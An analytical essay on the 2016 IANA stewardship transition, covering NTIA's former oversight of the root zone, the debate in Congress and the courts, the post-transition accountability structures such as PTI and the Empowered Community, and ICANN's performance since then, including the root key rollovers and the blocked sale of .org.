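# The 2016 IANA stewardship transition as evidence that multistakeholder bodies can run critical infrastructure

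## What did the US government give up in 2016, and why did Congress object?

In the IANA stewardship transition, the US government gave up its last contractual oversight of the internet's central registries on 1 October 2016. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is an old name for the job of keeping those registries. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, had done that job since 2000 under contract to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NTIA let the contract expire, and no other government took its place. Oversight passed to ICANN and to the engineers, companies, civil society groups, users and governments that take part in its work. Supporters call this kind of shared decision-making multistakeholder governance.

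They also point to the transition as proof that it works. NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*, a page on the agency's current website, calls the handover "a powerful demonstration of the success of the multistakeholder system". Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor, took part in the transition and wrote a history of it. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), he argued that artificial intelligence poses much the same problem as domain names did, because no single state can easily control the global infrastructure and states are too hostile to one another to govern it jointly. How well the transition supports that comparison depends first on how much Washington gave up.

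### Three lists

The internet is a set of separate networks whose owners voluntarily follow common standards so that they can reach one another. Somebody has to keep lists of the names and numbers in use, or two networks might use the same one for different things. The IANA functions consist of keeping these lists. *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016), a legal opinion from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gives the fullest official description of the functions.

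One list covers numbers, including the Internet Protocol (IP) address that every connected device needs. ICANN allocates large blocks of these addresses to five regional registries, which divide them among internet providers. Another list covers protocol parameters, the codes that programs use to communicate, such as the "404" that a web server returns when a page is missing. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community of engineers, writes the standards, and ICANN keeps the public record of the codes.

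People fought over the remaining list, the root zone of the domain name system (DNS). The DNS is the distributed directory that turns a name such as www.gao.gov into the numerical address computers use, in this case 161.203.16.77. The part of a name after the last dot (.com, .org, .fr) is its top-level domain. The root zone is the master list of top-level domains, more than 1,400 of them in 2016, with the servers that answer for each. To find www.gao.gov, a computer may query a root server, which directs it to the .gov servers. Those direct it to the gao.gov servers, which supply the address. Computers store recent answers, so many lookups skip the root server. Twelve organisations operate the thirteen root servers, which all use the same root zone file. That file contains nothing about individual websites, which matters for the censorship argument below.

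### One change to the root zone

In slides about its role, NTIA (2014) gave the example of an imaginary domain, .ntia, whose operator wants to replace a name server. Before October 2016, the operator would submit this request through ICANN's online system. ICANN staff would check that it was complete, confirm it with the domain's registered contacts, and test the technical details. They would then send it to NTIA and copy Verisign, the company that runs .com and edits the root zone.

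NTIA officials checked whether the message had come securely, whether it included the standard summary of changes, whether ICANN had certified that it followed its procedures, and whether the message asked for authorisation. They did not judge the change itself. If all was in order, they authorised Verisign to proceed. Verisign then ran its own technical checks, edited the root zone file and published it for the root server operators to collect. New top-level domains, and transfers of existing ones to a new operator, needed an extra report from ICANN, which NTIA checked for gaps and errors. In November 2014 NTIA handled 47 changes to the root zone file, 30 changes to the database of contact details, and 22 new or transferred domains. It answered every request within 24 hours.

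After the transition the operator, ICANN and Verisign do what they did before. The request simply no longer goes to Washington.

Removing even this step took some care. Verisign and ICANN's *Root Zone Administrator Proposal Related to the IANA Functions Stewardship Transition* (2015) proposed duplicating the whole system, with ICANN confirming each change in the copy while NTIA went on authorising it in the original. The two organisations would compare the resulting files twice a day for three months, and any unexplained difference would restart the three months. ICANN (2016) announced that the 90-day test had ended on 6 July with no unexplained differences. The test was good engineering practice but weak evidence about governance. An approval step that always ends in approval leaves the output unchanged, so the test could only show that the software worked without it.

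According to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016), the agency released Verisign from the duty to seek authorisation only on 20 October, slightly after the transition date, and Verisign's new contract with ICANN took effect four days later. ICANN's summary, *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* (2016), says the contract ran for eight years at a nominal fee and let the community, after three years, require ICANN to move the work to another company. Verisign and ICANN have since renewed the contract, according to the company's announcement in CircleID's *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement*.

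### The power NTIA never used

NTIA called its role clerical, and its record supports that description. *The Future of Internet Governance*, a Congressional Research Service briefing issued a month before the handover, states that NTIA had never refused to approve a change that ICANN sent it.

NTIA's authority over root zone changes was much broader than the checklist in the slides. The authorisation requirement dates from October 1998, when NTIA amended its agreement with Network Solutions, the firm that edited the root zone before Verisign bought it. The amendment required the company to obtain NTIA's "written direction" before making or rejecting any change. A former official told GAO that NTIA had worried about the company seizing unilateral control of the file. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director and a critic of the organisation, pointed out in a reader's comment under CircleID's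 *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014) that the agency had written its own checklist, could drop it at any time, and could send Verisign instructions that ICANN had never seen.

The contract with ICANN gave the US government a second kind of leverage because it came up for renewal. NTIA opened it to competition in 2012, and GAO counted 18 extra tasks in the version that ICANN won, including performance standards and a complaints procedure. NTIA had added many of these tasks because people in the internet community wanted ICANN to be more accountable. According to the Congressional Research Service, that community saw the US role as a "backstop", a check on ICANN if it went bankrupt, failed at its job or fell under the control of one faction.

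The US government gave up a clerical task and a reserve power, and the argument was about the reserve power. The government had never refused an authorisation, but that does not show how much the power mattered. One would expect the same record whether authorisation was an empty formality or ICANN behaved well because the government could refuse.

### Why Washington let go

American officials had promised from the start to give up their role. In July 1997, President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to make domain name governance "private and competitive", and in June 1998 the department committed to letting the private sector lead. People involved at the time told GAO that they had expected to finish by 1999 or 2000.

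They were not, and Mueller's explanation is that few people trusted ICANN. Its leaders resisted an elected board. When users elected some critics, the other directors isolated them, and ICANN then abolished the elections. NTIA also resisted change. In one letter, CircleID reported, the agency told ICANN that it was not discussing any change of roles in the root zone and had no plans to do so.

This became harder to defend abroad. American diplomats were telling other governments to keep out of running the internet while their own government held a contract that no other had. In Dubai in 2012, at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, 89 countries backed a resolution to expand the ITU's authority over internet matters, leaving the United States in the minority. Mueller thinks this persuaded the Obama administration to do what its predecessors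 had promised. In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed American mass surveillance, which made the ICANN contract look worse even though the two were unrelated. That October the internet's own technical organisations issued the Montevideo Statement, which called for faster "globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", with all governments taking part on an equal footing.

On 14 March 2014 NTIA (2014) announced that it would hand over its role if ICANN could bring the interested parties together to write an acceptable plan. The plan had to have broad community support and meet four principles:

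- strengthen multistakeholder governance;
- keep the DNS secure, stable and resilient;
- give the organisations around the world that rely on the IANA functions the service they need and expect;
- keep the internet open.

NTIA added that it would reject any plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental body, which ruled out the ITU. In June 2016, NTIA accepted the community's plan, which included new powers over ICANN's board.

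### What the critics feared

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the opposition, and the transcript of his 14 September hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016), contains most of its case. Cruz called the ICANN community a "mini UN" in which China, Iran and Russia had a voice. He dwelt on Fadi Chehadé, who had recently left as ICANN's chief executive. Chehadé had said that ICANN would lose part of its legitimacy if it did not engage with China, and he had since gone to lead a working group for a Chinese state-backed internet conference.

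At the same hearing, NTIA's head replied in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* (Strickling, 2016) that governments could only advise ICANN and that their officials could not vote on its board. He added that the board had to give special weight only to advice to which no government formally objected, so the United States could deny any advice that weight by objecting. This answers the concern about formal power well, but it is weaker on the informal influence that Cruz was describing with the Chehadé story. Strickling also argued that keeping the contract would give authoritarian governments their best argument for UN control. He reported that almost 30 of the 89 countries from Dubai had since joined a consensus of governments to move the plan forward.

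Cruz pointed out that the First Amendment binds the government and not private bodies, so once NTIA left, nothing in the Constitution would stop ICANN from suppressing speech. Strickling answered that nobody had plausibly explained how the transition could lead to censorship, and that the contract was too narrow to protect speech anyway. The structure of the root zone supports Strickling. Whoever controls it could delete all of .org, but could not use it to remove a single website under .org, let alone a single page. Cruz's argument still applies to the extreme case of deleting a top-level domain for political reasons. A federal agency that approved such a deletion might have been held accountable under the First Amendment, while ICANN would not be.

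Critics had a more practical worry about .mil and .gov, which the US military and American public bodies use. No contract with ICANN confirmed that these domains belonged to the United States. In June 2016 NTIA and ICANN exchanged letters in which ICANN agreed not to reassign either domain without NTIA's written approval. This fell short of the permanent, binding contract critics wanted.

Another objection rested on the Constitution's Property Clause, under which only Congress may dispose of federal property. One opponent, quoted in Domain Name Wire (2016), accused the administration of giving away "valuable, critical property" without legal authority. Cruz and three other senior Republicans had asked GAO about this, and its lawyers answered two days before the hearing that neither the root zone file nor the DNS was likely to be government property. They found no federal patent, copyright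 or trademark in either. The file was only a list of facts, like a telephone directory, so copyright law did not protect it. Anyone could also download a copy, so no one had the right to exclude others that normally marks ownership.

GAO's lawyers did find some federal property. NTIA had ten data cartridges and several ring binders, which it would keep, and it was entitled to ICANN's and Verisign's work until their agreements expired. Ending an agreement early would dispose of that entitlement, but NTIA had the authority to do so, and letting an agreement expire would not dispose of any property. GAO qualified its conclusions, noting that no court had ruled on the question and that the 1980s defence contracts under which researchers built the DNS were missing. It took no view on whether the transition was wise, and said Congress could legislate to keep direct American oversight.

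The last objection, which I think deserved the most attention at the time, was that the transition could not be reversed, while delaying it would do little harm.

NTIA could extend the contract until September 2019, and ICANN's community had not yet settled questions such as legal jurisdiction and human rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the full committee, added that an independent panel had found that July that an ICANN board committee had failed several transparency obligations and given requests "cavalier treatment". Supporters replied that a delay would make the world think the US government had never meant to leave. Grassley's example also weakens the case for keeping the American contract, since these failures happened while it was in force.

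### Congress and the court

No statute gave the government authority over the DNS, but Congress controlled NTIA's budget. In December 2014 it barred the agency from spending money to relinquish its role during the fiscal year, and it renewed the ban a year later. NTIA extended the contract to 30 September 2016, the day the second ban expired.

Members also tried to legislate. In June 2015, the House passed the DOTCOM Act (Domain Openness Through Continued Oversight Matters) by 378 votes to 25. The bill would have allowed the transition to go ahead 30 legislative days after NTIA certified that the plan met NTIA's published criteria and that ICANN had adopted the necessary bylaws. The Senate never passed its version. Cruz's Protecting Internet Freedom Act, from June 2016, would have forbidden the transition unless Congress passed a law to permit it.

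At the September hearing, Cruz warned Commerce Department staff that they had broken the spending ban and risked up to two years in prison (CircleID, *US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing Held on IANA Transition*, 2016). The threat was not carried out, and at the end of the month *The ICANN and IANA Transition End Game II* (Rosenzweig, 2016) reported that Congress had passed a stopgap budget with no new ban and left Washington.

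On the night of 28 September, Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued in federal court in Texas. They argued that the transition would leave them subject to ICANN's "unchecked control" (quoted in UPI, 2016) and that it gave away federal property without the consent of Congress. The U.S. government answered that NTIA had announced its intentions months earlier and that the states had no excuse for suing at the last minute. On 30 September, Judge George Hanks refused to intervene, and the contract expired at midnight.

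Hanks gave his reasons a few days later. Murphy (2016) reported in *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* that the judge found the states had not shown that they were likely to win, that they faced irreparable harm, or that an injunction would serve the public interest. Their lawyers had offered only statements about what "might" or "could" happen. Hanks also saw a problem with examples like Grassley's, since any past misconduct by ICANN had taken place under the oversight that the states wanted to keep. The ruling was on emergency relief, so no court ever tried the property and free speech claims in full.

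### Three claims in one

The statement that the transition vindicates multistakeholder governance combines three claims, which need different evidence.

The first is that a multistakeholder community can design an institution. It produced a plan that NTIA accepted, but the US government had set the conditions, ruled out the main alternative and kept the right to reject the plan.

The second is that such a community can operate critical infrastructure. ICANN and Verisign were already doing this before 2016, with Washington's approval, which it always gave. If the root zone has kept working since, that is stronger evidence for the operators than for the change in oversight.

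The third is that the community can hold the operator to account without a government behind it. Nothing could substitute for this part of NTIA's role before the transition. The useful evidence comes from open conflicts between ICANN's board and part of its community, since we learn little about accountability from a quiet year.

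## What replaced American oversight?

The plan that took effect in October 2016 divided NTIA's role among several bodies. The organisations that depend on each of the three lists now deal with the list-keeper through their own contracts, agreements and committees. A new legal body, the Empowered Community, has powers over ICANN's board.

### Two groups and one deadline

In the summer of 2014 ICANN set up a coordinating group of 30 people from 13 communities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the group asked the people who depended on each list to write a proposal, then merged the three. The regional address registries wrote the proposal on numbers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force wrote the one on protocol parameters. The proposal on names came from a working group with 19 appointed members and 115 other participants.

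None of these proposals had to address ICANN's board, and many participants doubted that ICANN was ready to operate without American oversight. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, seven participants who looked back on the transition in 2022, trace the change to ICANN's London meeting that summer. The factions of the Generic Names Supporting Organization, which makes policy for domains such as .com, issued their first joint statement there. They wanted a way to hold the board to account once NTIA's oversight ended.

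ICANN then created a parallel group on accountability. Anyone could take part in its discussions, but only members appointed by ICANN's constituent bodies counted towards a consensus. The group divided its work into reforms that ICANN had to make, or commit to, before the handover (Work Stream 1) and reforms that could wait (Work Stream 2). NTIA called the transition plan and the accountability reforms "directly linked" and would not give up its oversight role until it had both.

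### Why names took longest

The proposals on numbers and protocols were ready in January 2015, but the names group missed that deadline. The Congressional Research Service suggests a structural reason. The address registries and the engineers were outside bodies that already had agreements with ICANN, so they could still complain about bad service if NTIA left. For names, ICANN both ran the registry and hosted the policy-making, so without NTIA it would be supervising its own work.

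The group had two main options. It could create an outside organisation to hold the contract, as NTIA had, and award it to ICANN or a competitor. Or it could give ICANN the authority and make ICANN more accountable. An outside organisation could still have threatened to take the contract away from ICANN, but it would have needed an overseer of its own. Giving ICANN the authority avoided the need for another overseer, but it meant trusting the body that people were worried about.

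The compromise was a new company, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). ICANN took over NTIA's role of awarding the names contract, and PTI took over the work ICANN had done under it. PTI is a subsidiary of ICANN, so ICANN's supervision of it is not independent. However, keeping the registry work in a separate company under a separate contract makes it easier to move elsewhere.

The compromise also tied the names plan to the accountability group's work. The names community would accept ICANN as overseer only if somebody could overrule its board. In a draft annex to the accountability group's report, ICANN's working group marked the powers the names proposal depended on, including removing directors, recalling the whole board, and challenging board decisions about a separation from PTI.

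### Checks on the list-keepers

The address registries have the most conventional arrangement. Curran (2016) reported in *IANA Stewardship Transition Completed* that the five registries signed a service contract with ICANN on 29 June 2016. The contract took effect when the NTIA contract expired. A review committee with three representatives from each region checks whether the service meets the agreed standard.

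The engineers changed almost nothing. They kept their existing agreements with ICANN and their existing ways of supervising its work on protocol parameters.

The arrangements for names are more elaborate. A Customer Standing Committee monitors PTI's routine performance against the targets in its contract. Every five years, a team drawn from across the community conducts a broader IANA Function Review, and special reviews can take place in between. If the problems are serious enough, a separate working group can recommend taking the functions away from PTI.

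ICANN's board can turn that recommendation down. Under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the Empowered Community can then require the board to review its refusal. This power is weaker than the power to order the separation. Summaries of the plan also describe a stronger power, to "reject" such decisions.

These checks have since become a little less frequent. According to NRO's *ASO Decision on ICANN Fundamental Bylaws Amendments to Articles 17 and 18* (2026), the Customer Standing Committee's effectiveness will now be reviewed every five years instead of every three. The five-year interval between function reviews will run from the date the last team delivers its report rather than the date it first met. The address registries' communities raised no substantive concerns. The Empowered Community administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice*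 (2026) lists four of the community's five participants as approving the changes. It does not list the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which governments advise ICANN.

### A legal person without staff

A loose community cannot easily sue a corporation, so the accountability group needed to turn it into something that a court would recognise. In ICANN's *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016), the group called its answer "a simple legal vehicle". Article 6 of ICANN's Bylaws makes the Empowered Community a nonprofit association under California law with five participants:

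- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional address registries;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for domains such as .fr;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, for domains such as .com;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, for individual users;
- the GAC, for governments.

The association has no directors, officers, employees or property, and its address is ICANN's head office. Its power comes from being ICANN's "sole designator", which gives it the legal right under California's corporations code to name the nonprofit's directors. An earlier draft proposed a membership structure instead.

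The Empowered Community appoints 15 of ICANN's 16 voting directors, and ICANN's president holds the remaining seat. Appointing them is a formality because the community must accept whomever the nominating bodies choose, but it does have the power to remove them. Before taking a seat, each of the 15 signs a letter of resignation that takes effect if the community completes the removal procedure. ICANN has also promised never to dispute in court that the Empowered Community is a legal person.

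Its other powers are to:

- recall the whole board, except the president;
- reject ICANN's budgets, the separate budget for the IANA functions, and operating and strategic plans;
- reject changes to the ordinary bylaws;
- approve or block changes to the fundamental bylaws and articles of incorporation, and any sale of most of ICANN's assets;
- reject certain decisions about how PTI is governed;
- make the board review its refusal to act on an IANA Function Review or a proposed separation;
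- demand reconsideration of a decision, mediation or binding arbitration;
- inspect ICANN's records and start an investigation.

If ICANN ignores any of this, the Empowered Community can go to court. The arrangement therefore still relies on a government, but now through California's law and courts instead of a federal agency's contract.

Governments nominate no ICANN directors, but through the GAC they hold one of the five votes in the body that can remove the board. This also qualifies Strickling's assurance that they could only advise ICANN.

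### Rejecting a budget

The budget power shows how much agreement the community needs to act. Suppose ICANN's board approves a budget and its secretary notifies the Empowered Community on 1 May. The procedure in Annex D of ICANN's Bylaws would then run as follows.

| Deadline | Step | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May (21 days) | Any individual may petition one of the five participants to reject the budget | That participant accepts the petition |
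| 29 May (7 days) | The petitioning participant looks for allies | At least one other participant supports it |
| 19 June (21 days) | ICANN holds a public forum, which directors and its finance chief are expected to attend | The participants behind the petition do not withdraw it |
| 10 July (21 days) | Each participant supports, objects or abstains | At least four support, and no more than one objects |

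A petition to reject a budget must rest on a significant issue that somebody raised during public comment on the draft. ICANN's *Applicable Bylaws concerning the Empowered Community rejection action use case scenario*, a staff note to the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization, highlighted this rule and pointed out that ICANN covers the legal costs of participants who act in good faith. The Bylaws include principles for a caretaker budget, so a rejection need not leave ICANN without money.

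The rule in the last row of the table is stricter than it looks, because two abstentions are enough to prevent the budget's rejection, and a participant that misses the deadline counts as abstaining. If governments cannot agree on a position and the GAC abstains, the other four participants must all support rejection for it to succeed. The limit on objections adds nothing, because only one participant is left to object when four of the five support rejection.

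Drazek and colleagues call the threshold for challenging the board "relatively low" because three of the five participants are enough. Three can start an arbitration or remove a director chosen by ICANN's nominating committee, but challenging a budget requires 80%. A challenge can also fail in its early stages. In 2026 the At-Large Advisory Committee petitioned against a change to the ordinary bylaws, and BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* reports that the committee found no ally within the seven days allowed.

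### Arbitration for everyone else

The Empowered Community's powers are of little use to a single company or civil society group with a complaint. The Independent Review Process (IRP) is open to anyone harmed by an ICANN action that broke the organization's articles or bylaws. ICANN already had a version of this process, but the transition plan widened its scope and made the results binding.

Under the ICANN Bylaws, three arbitrators hear the case. Each side picks one and those two pick the third, normally from a standing panel of at least seven experts. The arbitrators examine the facts afresh instead of deferring to ICANN's account, but they may not replace the board's reasonable business judgment with their own. They should decide within six months, though nobody can bring a claim if the decision is late. Either side can appeal to the full standing panel.

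After a ruling, the board must say publicly whether it will comply. The ruling is final even if the board refuses, and the winner can ask a court to enforce it. If the Empowered Community brings the case and wins, the board has 30 days to comply. ICANN also pays the community's lawyers. Other claimants pay their own, which is a serious obstacle for a small organisation. The Bylaws commit ICANN to look for ways to help nonprofit claimants take part.

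The process covers only part of the IANA functions. It excludes claims about IP addresses and protocol parameters, and disputes over who should run a country's domain. It deals mainly with ICANN's conduct on names policy.

### Limits on government advice

The accountability group also had to address the fear that governments would take NTIA's place. NCUC's *Recommendation 11* explains that under the old bylaws, a board that went against any GAC advice had to give written reasons and look for a mutually acceptable solution. The GAC worked by consensus but could have switched to majority voting, which would have let a bare majority of governments force the board to negotiate.

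The new rules impose that duty only when the GAC reaches full consensus, with no formal objection. If talks fail, the board can reject the advice with a vote of at least 60%, or ten of its 16 directors. Major policy decisions already need a majority of all directors, which is nine, so rejecting the governments' consensus advice takes one more vote.

A further rule keeps governments from voting on disputes over their own advice. If the Empowered Community challenges a board action based on the GAC's consensus advice, the GAC loses its vote, and a step that would normally need four supporters needs three. For a recall of the whole board, this exception applies only if an arbitration panel has found that the board broke its own rules by following the advice.

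### Thirty-seven imagined failures

The accountability group looked for gaps in the design by devising 37 contingencies and asking how ICANN and its community could respond to each under the existing and proposed rules. (Drazek and colleagues count 38.) The Congressional Research Service lists five categories of contingency: insolvency, operational failure, legal or legislative action, failures of accountability inside ICANN, and failures of accountability to outsiders. The contingencies included a takeover of ICANN by one faction and a merger with an unaccountable third party.

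These "stress tests" were thought experiments run by the same people who were designing the remedies, but they did change the design. The GAC's possible switch to majority voting was Stress Test 18. In Stress Test 14, ICANN or NTIA cancelled their 2009 agreement, the Affirmation of Commitments, which provided for regular outside reviews of ICANN. Either side could do so at any time, so the group had the reviews written into the bylaws. In another scenario, ICANN moved abroad to escape lawsuits. ICANN's articles now require the Empowered Community and three-quarters of the board to approve any amendment, so the board cannot move ICANN out of California by itself. The exercise was good for finding missing rules, but it could not show whether five busy organisations would use them.

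### Why ICANN agreed

ICANN had promised to be accountable before. *ICANN as Regulator* reports that ICANN's first directors were chosen in a closed process and that many were unknown to the internet community. Mueller told Hendrix that the Commerce Department approved ICANN on the understanding that it would create a membership that would help elect the board. InternetNews' *ICANN Passes New Bylaws to Answer Critics* reported that ICANN had rewritten its bylaws to become a membership organisation with elected directors. At the same time, ICANN told the department that it was ready to begin taking over the DNS.

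Once it had the job, ICANN delayed the elections for three years and reduced the number of elected seats, then dropped the elections altogether. NTIA's contract prevented neither this nor the failures that Grassley cited. The situation changed in 2014, when NTIA offered ICANN its independence and attached conditions.

The demand for reform came from the community. NTIA's four published principles did not mention the powers of ICANN's board, and the joint statement in London came three months later. But NTIA backed the demand and, in Mueller's account, made it a condition of the transition. Because NTIA also insisted on broad community support, a group such as the names community could hold up the whole plan until it got the powers it wanted. In its *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016), NTIA announced that it intended to let the contract expire only after reviewing ICANN's report on the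 tasks the plan required.

People involved knew that this pressure would end with the contract. ICANN's *Annex 12* (2015), a draft recommendation on Work Stream 2, records the accountability group's worry that ICANN might have little incentive to carry out the later reforms after the transition. The group asked for an interim bylaw committing ICANN to those reforms. A few months later, in a letter reproduced by Domain Mondo (2016), ICANN's board chair, Steve Crocker, suggested settling a dispute about advice to the board during the implementation phase or Work Stream 2, away from "the immediate pressure of the deadline".

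What happened to the two work streams supports the worry. In May 2016, four months before the contract expired, ICANN's board adopted new bylaws containing the main reforms from Work Stream 1, which NTIA was waiting for. The group had planned to finish Work Stream 2 by the end of that year, but in October 2021 ICANN was still publishing a road map for carrying it out. Drazek and colleagues list transparency, staff accountability and the ombudsman's office among the unfinished items. The standing panel of arbitrators, an older obligation, was also unfinished. The comparison is imperfect because the group had put the less urgent reforms in Work Stream 2, and some of the remaining work fell to the community's own organisations.

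ICANN's community designed the accountability reforms, and ICANN adopted them, before the US government gave up its oversight. The pressure for reform came largely from the government's refusal to leave without it, which undercuts the usual account of a community that designed its own institution. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), a paper on institutions and AI governance, gets the order of events wrong when it presents the transition as "institutional evolution under selection pressure", in which the community developed stronger accountability as the government withdrew.

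The community, not NTIA, designed PTI, the Empowered Community and the voting thresholds, and it deserves credit for them. NTIA's staff could hardly have written rules that so many rival groups would accept. But getting ICANN to submit to a check on its power was a separate achievement, and the community had been trying to do that since 1998 without success.

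## How has the system performed since 2016?

The registries have run smoothly since October 2016. PTI, the ICANN subsidiary that maintains them, meets nearly all its service targets, and ICANN has twice replaced the root zone's main cryptographic key without serious trouble. ICANN also refused a wartime request to cut off Russia's domains. ICANN's record on accountability is weaker. The Empowered Community has apparently never forced the board to do anything, and the board blocked the sale of the .org registry in 2020 shortly after California's attorney general urged it to.

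### Service targets

PTI has 64 targets for its work on names, many of them time limits on one step in handling a request. The Customer Standing Committee checks PTI's results against these targets every month. PTI met all 64 in May 2025, according to ICANN's *CSC Findings of IANA Naming Function Performance Report* (2025), and again in June and November 2025 and January 2026. It missed one target in each of four other months: July and September 2025 and February and May 2026. ICANN attributes the May 2026 miss to a technical check that took 12.69 minutes, over the ten-minute limit.

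Performance was worse in December 2025. IANA reported that a bug had stalled outgoing email from the root zone management system, and a notification due within 60 seconds took more than 16 hours. Staff sent messages by hand until they could fix the bug. PTI missed four targets that month, but the committee reported "no cause for concern" in findings that ICANN published.

The address registries are similarly forgiving. While their review committee was drafting its report on 2025, a member pointed out in an email exchange with Valdez (2026, *2025 IANA Numbering Service Review Committee Report Draft*) that reverse DNS, which finds the name belonging to an address, had met its target only 80% of the time. Buerger (2026, *2025 IANA Numbering Services Review Committee Report*) then announced that the committee had found no issues with IANA's ability to deliver the service or comply with the agreement.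 That may well be sensible, since customers care more about correct allocations than about an occasional slow response, but it makes the committees' verdicts less informative than the raw figures.

The broader reviews of the names work reached the same conclusion. The second began in 2023, and ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025) found "no areas of performance deficiency". None of its four recommendations called for PTI to improve its service, but two exposed gaps in the oversight. The reviewers had spent time on problems in PTI's contract that earlier amendments had already fixed, because they could not easily find the amendments. They also could not identify who had authority over the security policy that PTI had to follow under its contract. The Bylaws called for a comparison of PTI's performance with the previous review period, but the reviewers did not make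 one, reasoning that the first review's recommendations would not have affected the figures. ICANN reports that the board approved all four recommendations in September 2025.

### Replacing the root key

The riskiest operation of the decade was replacing the root zone's key signing key (KSK). Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures under a system called DNSSEC, which lets computers check that DNS answers are genuine. The KSK signs the root zone's other keys, and resolvers, the servers that look up names for an internet provider's customers, store a copy of it. If ICANN starts using a new KSK and a resolver that checks signatures has only the old one, the resolver rejects genuine answers, and websites and email stop working for its users.

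ICANN publishes a new root key-signing key (KSK) long before using it, so that resolvers can learn to trust it, and revokes the old one only after the switch. It planned the first replacement for 11 October 2017 but postponed it because of what ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) calls "confusing signals" in the root server system. The replacement took place on 11 October 2018. More than two weeks later, ICANN had heard of only a handful of affected resolvers and two internet providers with outages that might have been related.

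ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) announced that no problem had come close to the community's threshold for going back to the old key. On the mailing list where it was posted, an engineer asked how an ordinary user could recognise a failure caused by the new key. APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific address registry, thought the claim of no significant outage might deserve "further investigation", because much of the evidence for it was a lack of complaints. Still, a widespread failure would have been hard to miss.

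The second replacement took longer. ICANN explained in July 2026 that the pandemic had disrupted the ceremonies at which it uses the key, and that new security hardware had then required a new key. By then, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key. ICANN switched to it on schedule on 11 October 2026.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major disruption in the first days after the root zone's key was changed. It did report that one administrator's mail servers, which ran older versions of Ubuntu, could no longer look up signed domains, and that another user's Asus router recognised only the old key. On 15 October ICANN said the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN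 plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

These replacements are the best operational evidence for the new arrangement. ICANN's leaders had to decide whether to take a risk with the whole internet, and they no longer needed NTIA's approval. They waited when the data looked wrong and went ahead once engineers had explained it. However, the design team had published its plan for the first replacement in March 2016, while the American contract was still in force.

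### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, and to shut down root servers on Russian soil. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, turned down a similar request to withdraw Russian networks' IP addresses.

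Senator Cruz had worried that ICANN, free of the First Amendment, might delete a top-level domain for political reasons. In this case a government asked it to do that, with much of the world sympathetic, and ICANN declined. The refusal is much weaker evidence against his other prediction, that Russia, China and Iran would gain control of ICANN, because an ICANN under Russian influence would also have refused. Nor did refusing require ICANN to defy the US government, which had not asked for the disconnection. In April the Treasury issued a licence that let American firms keep providing internet communications services in Russia.

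The dispute over .amazon is better evidence about foreign influence. Governments delayed an American company's application for years but failed to stop it. Brazil and Peru objected when the retailer Amazon applied for the name. Governments advised against the application by consensus in 2013, and ICANN's board rejected it the next year. In July 2017 an arbitration panel found that the board had followed the governments without making its own judgment and told it to reconsider. In May 2019 the board let the application go ahead over Brazil's objections.

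### The sale of .org

The most serious threat of capture came from private equity. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports internet standards and access, announced the sale of Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new investment firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry ran more than ten million .org names. Five months earlier, ICANN had removed the limit on .org price increases, although nearly all of more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Fadi Chehadé, the former ICANN chief executive whose ties to China had alarmed Cruz, had advised Ethos.

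ICANN's contract with the registry gave it the right to approve or refuse a change of control. Nonprofits campaigned against the sale because they feared higher prices and less protection for their websites. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises charities in the state, asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April he urged ICANN to reject the deal and said his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. ICANN then postponed a decision it had been close to making. On 30 April the board refused consent, citing the registry's change from a nonprofit into a business with duties to investors and the deal's $360 million of debt.

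The board made the decision itself, and it had been asking the registry difficult questions for months, so it might have refused consent even without Becerra's letter. But the timing suggests that the letter influenced the decision. Campaigners could persuade and publicize, but the Empowered Community had no power over this kind of consent. Becerra, a state official, was the only outsider who could credibly threaten ICANN with legal consequences. His authority over California charities also predated the transition, so the outcome is poor evidence that the new accountability rules work.

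### Unused powers and late reviews

The Empowered Community has approved changes to ICANN's fundamental bylaws and, as a formality, appointed directors. It has done much less to oppose the board. Drazek and colleagues wrote that, as of September 2022, the community had not been concerned enough to use any of its listed powers. The 2025 function review found that the community had taken no action under the bylaws on PTI's governance, budget or possible separation. The At-Large Advisory Committee brought a petition in 2026, but it failed because no other group supported it.

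Drazek and his co-authors, who helped to build the system, credit its design for the lack of conflict and believe that the powers encourage the board to listen. That is plausible, because a board that knows it can be overruled may give way before any vote. But, as with NTIA's unused power over the root zone, the record would look the same if the five organisations lacked the will to act.

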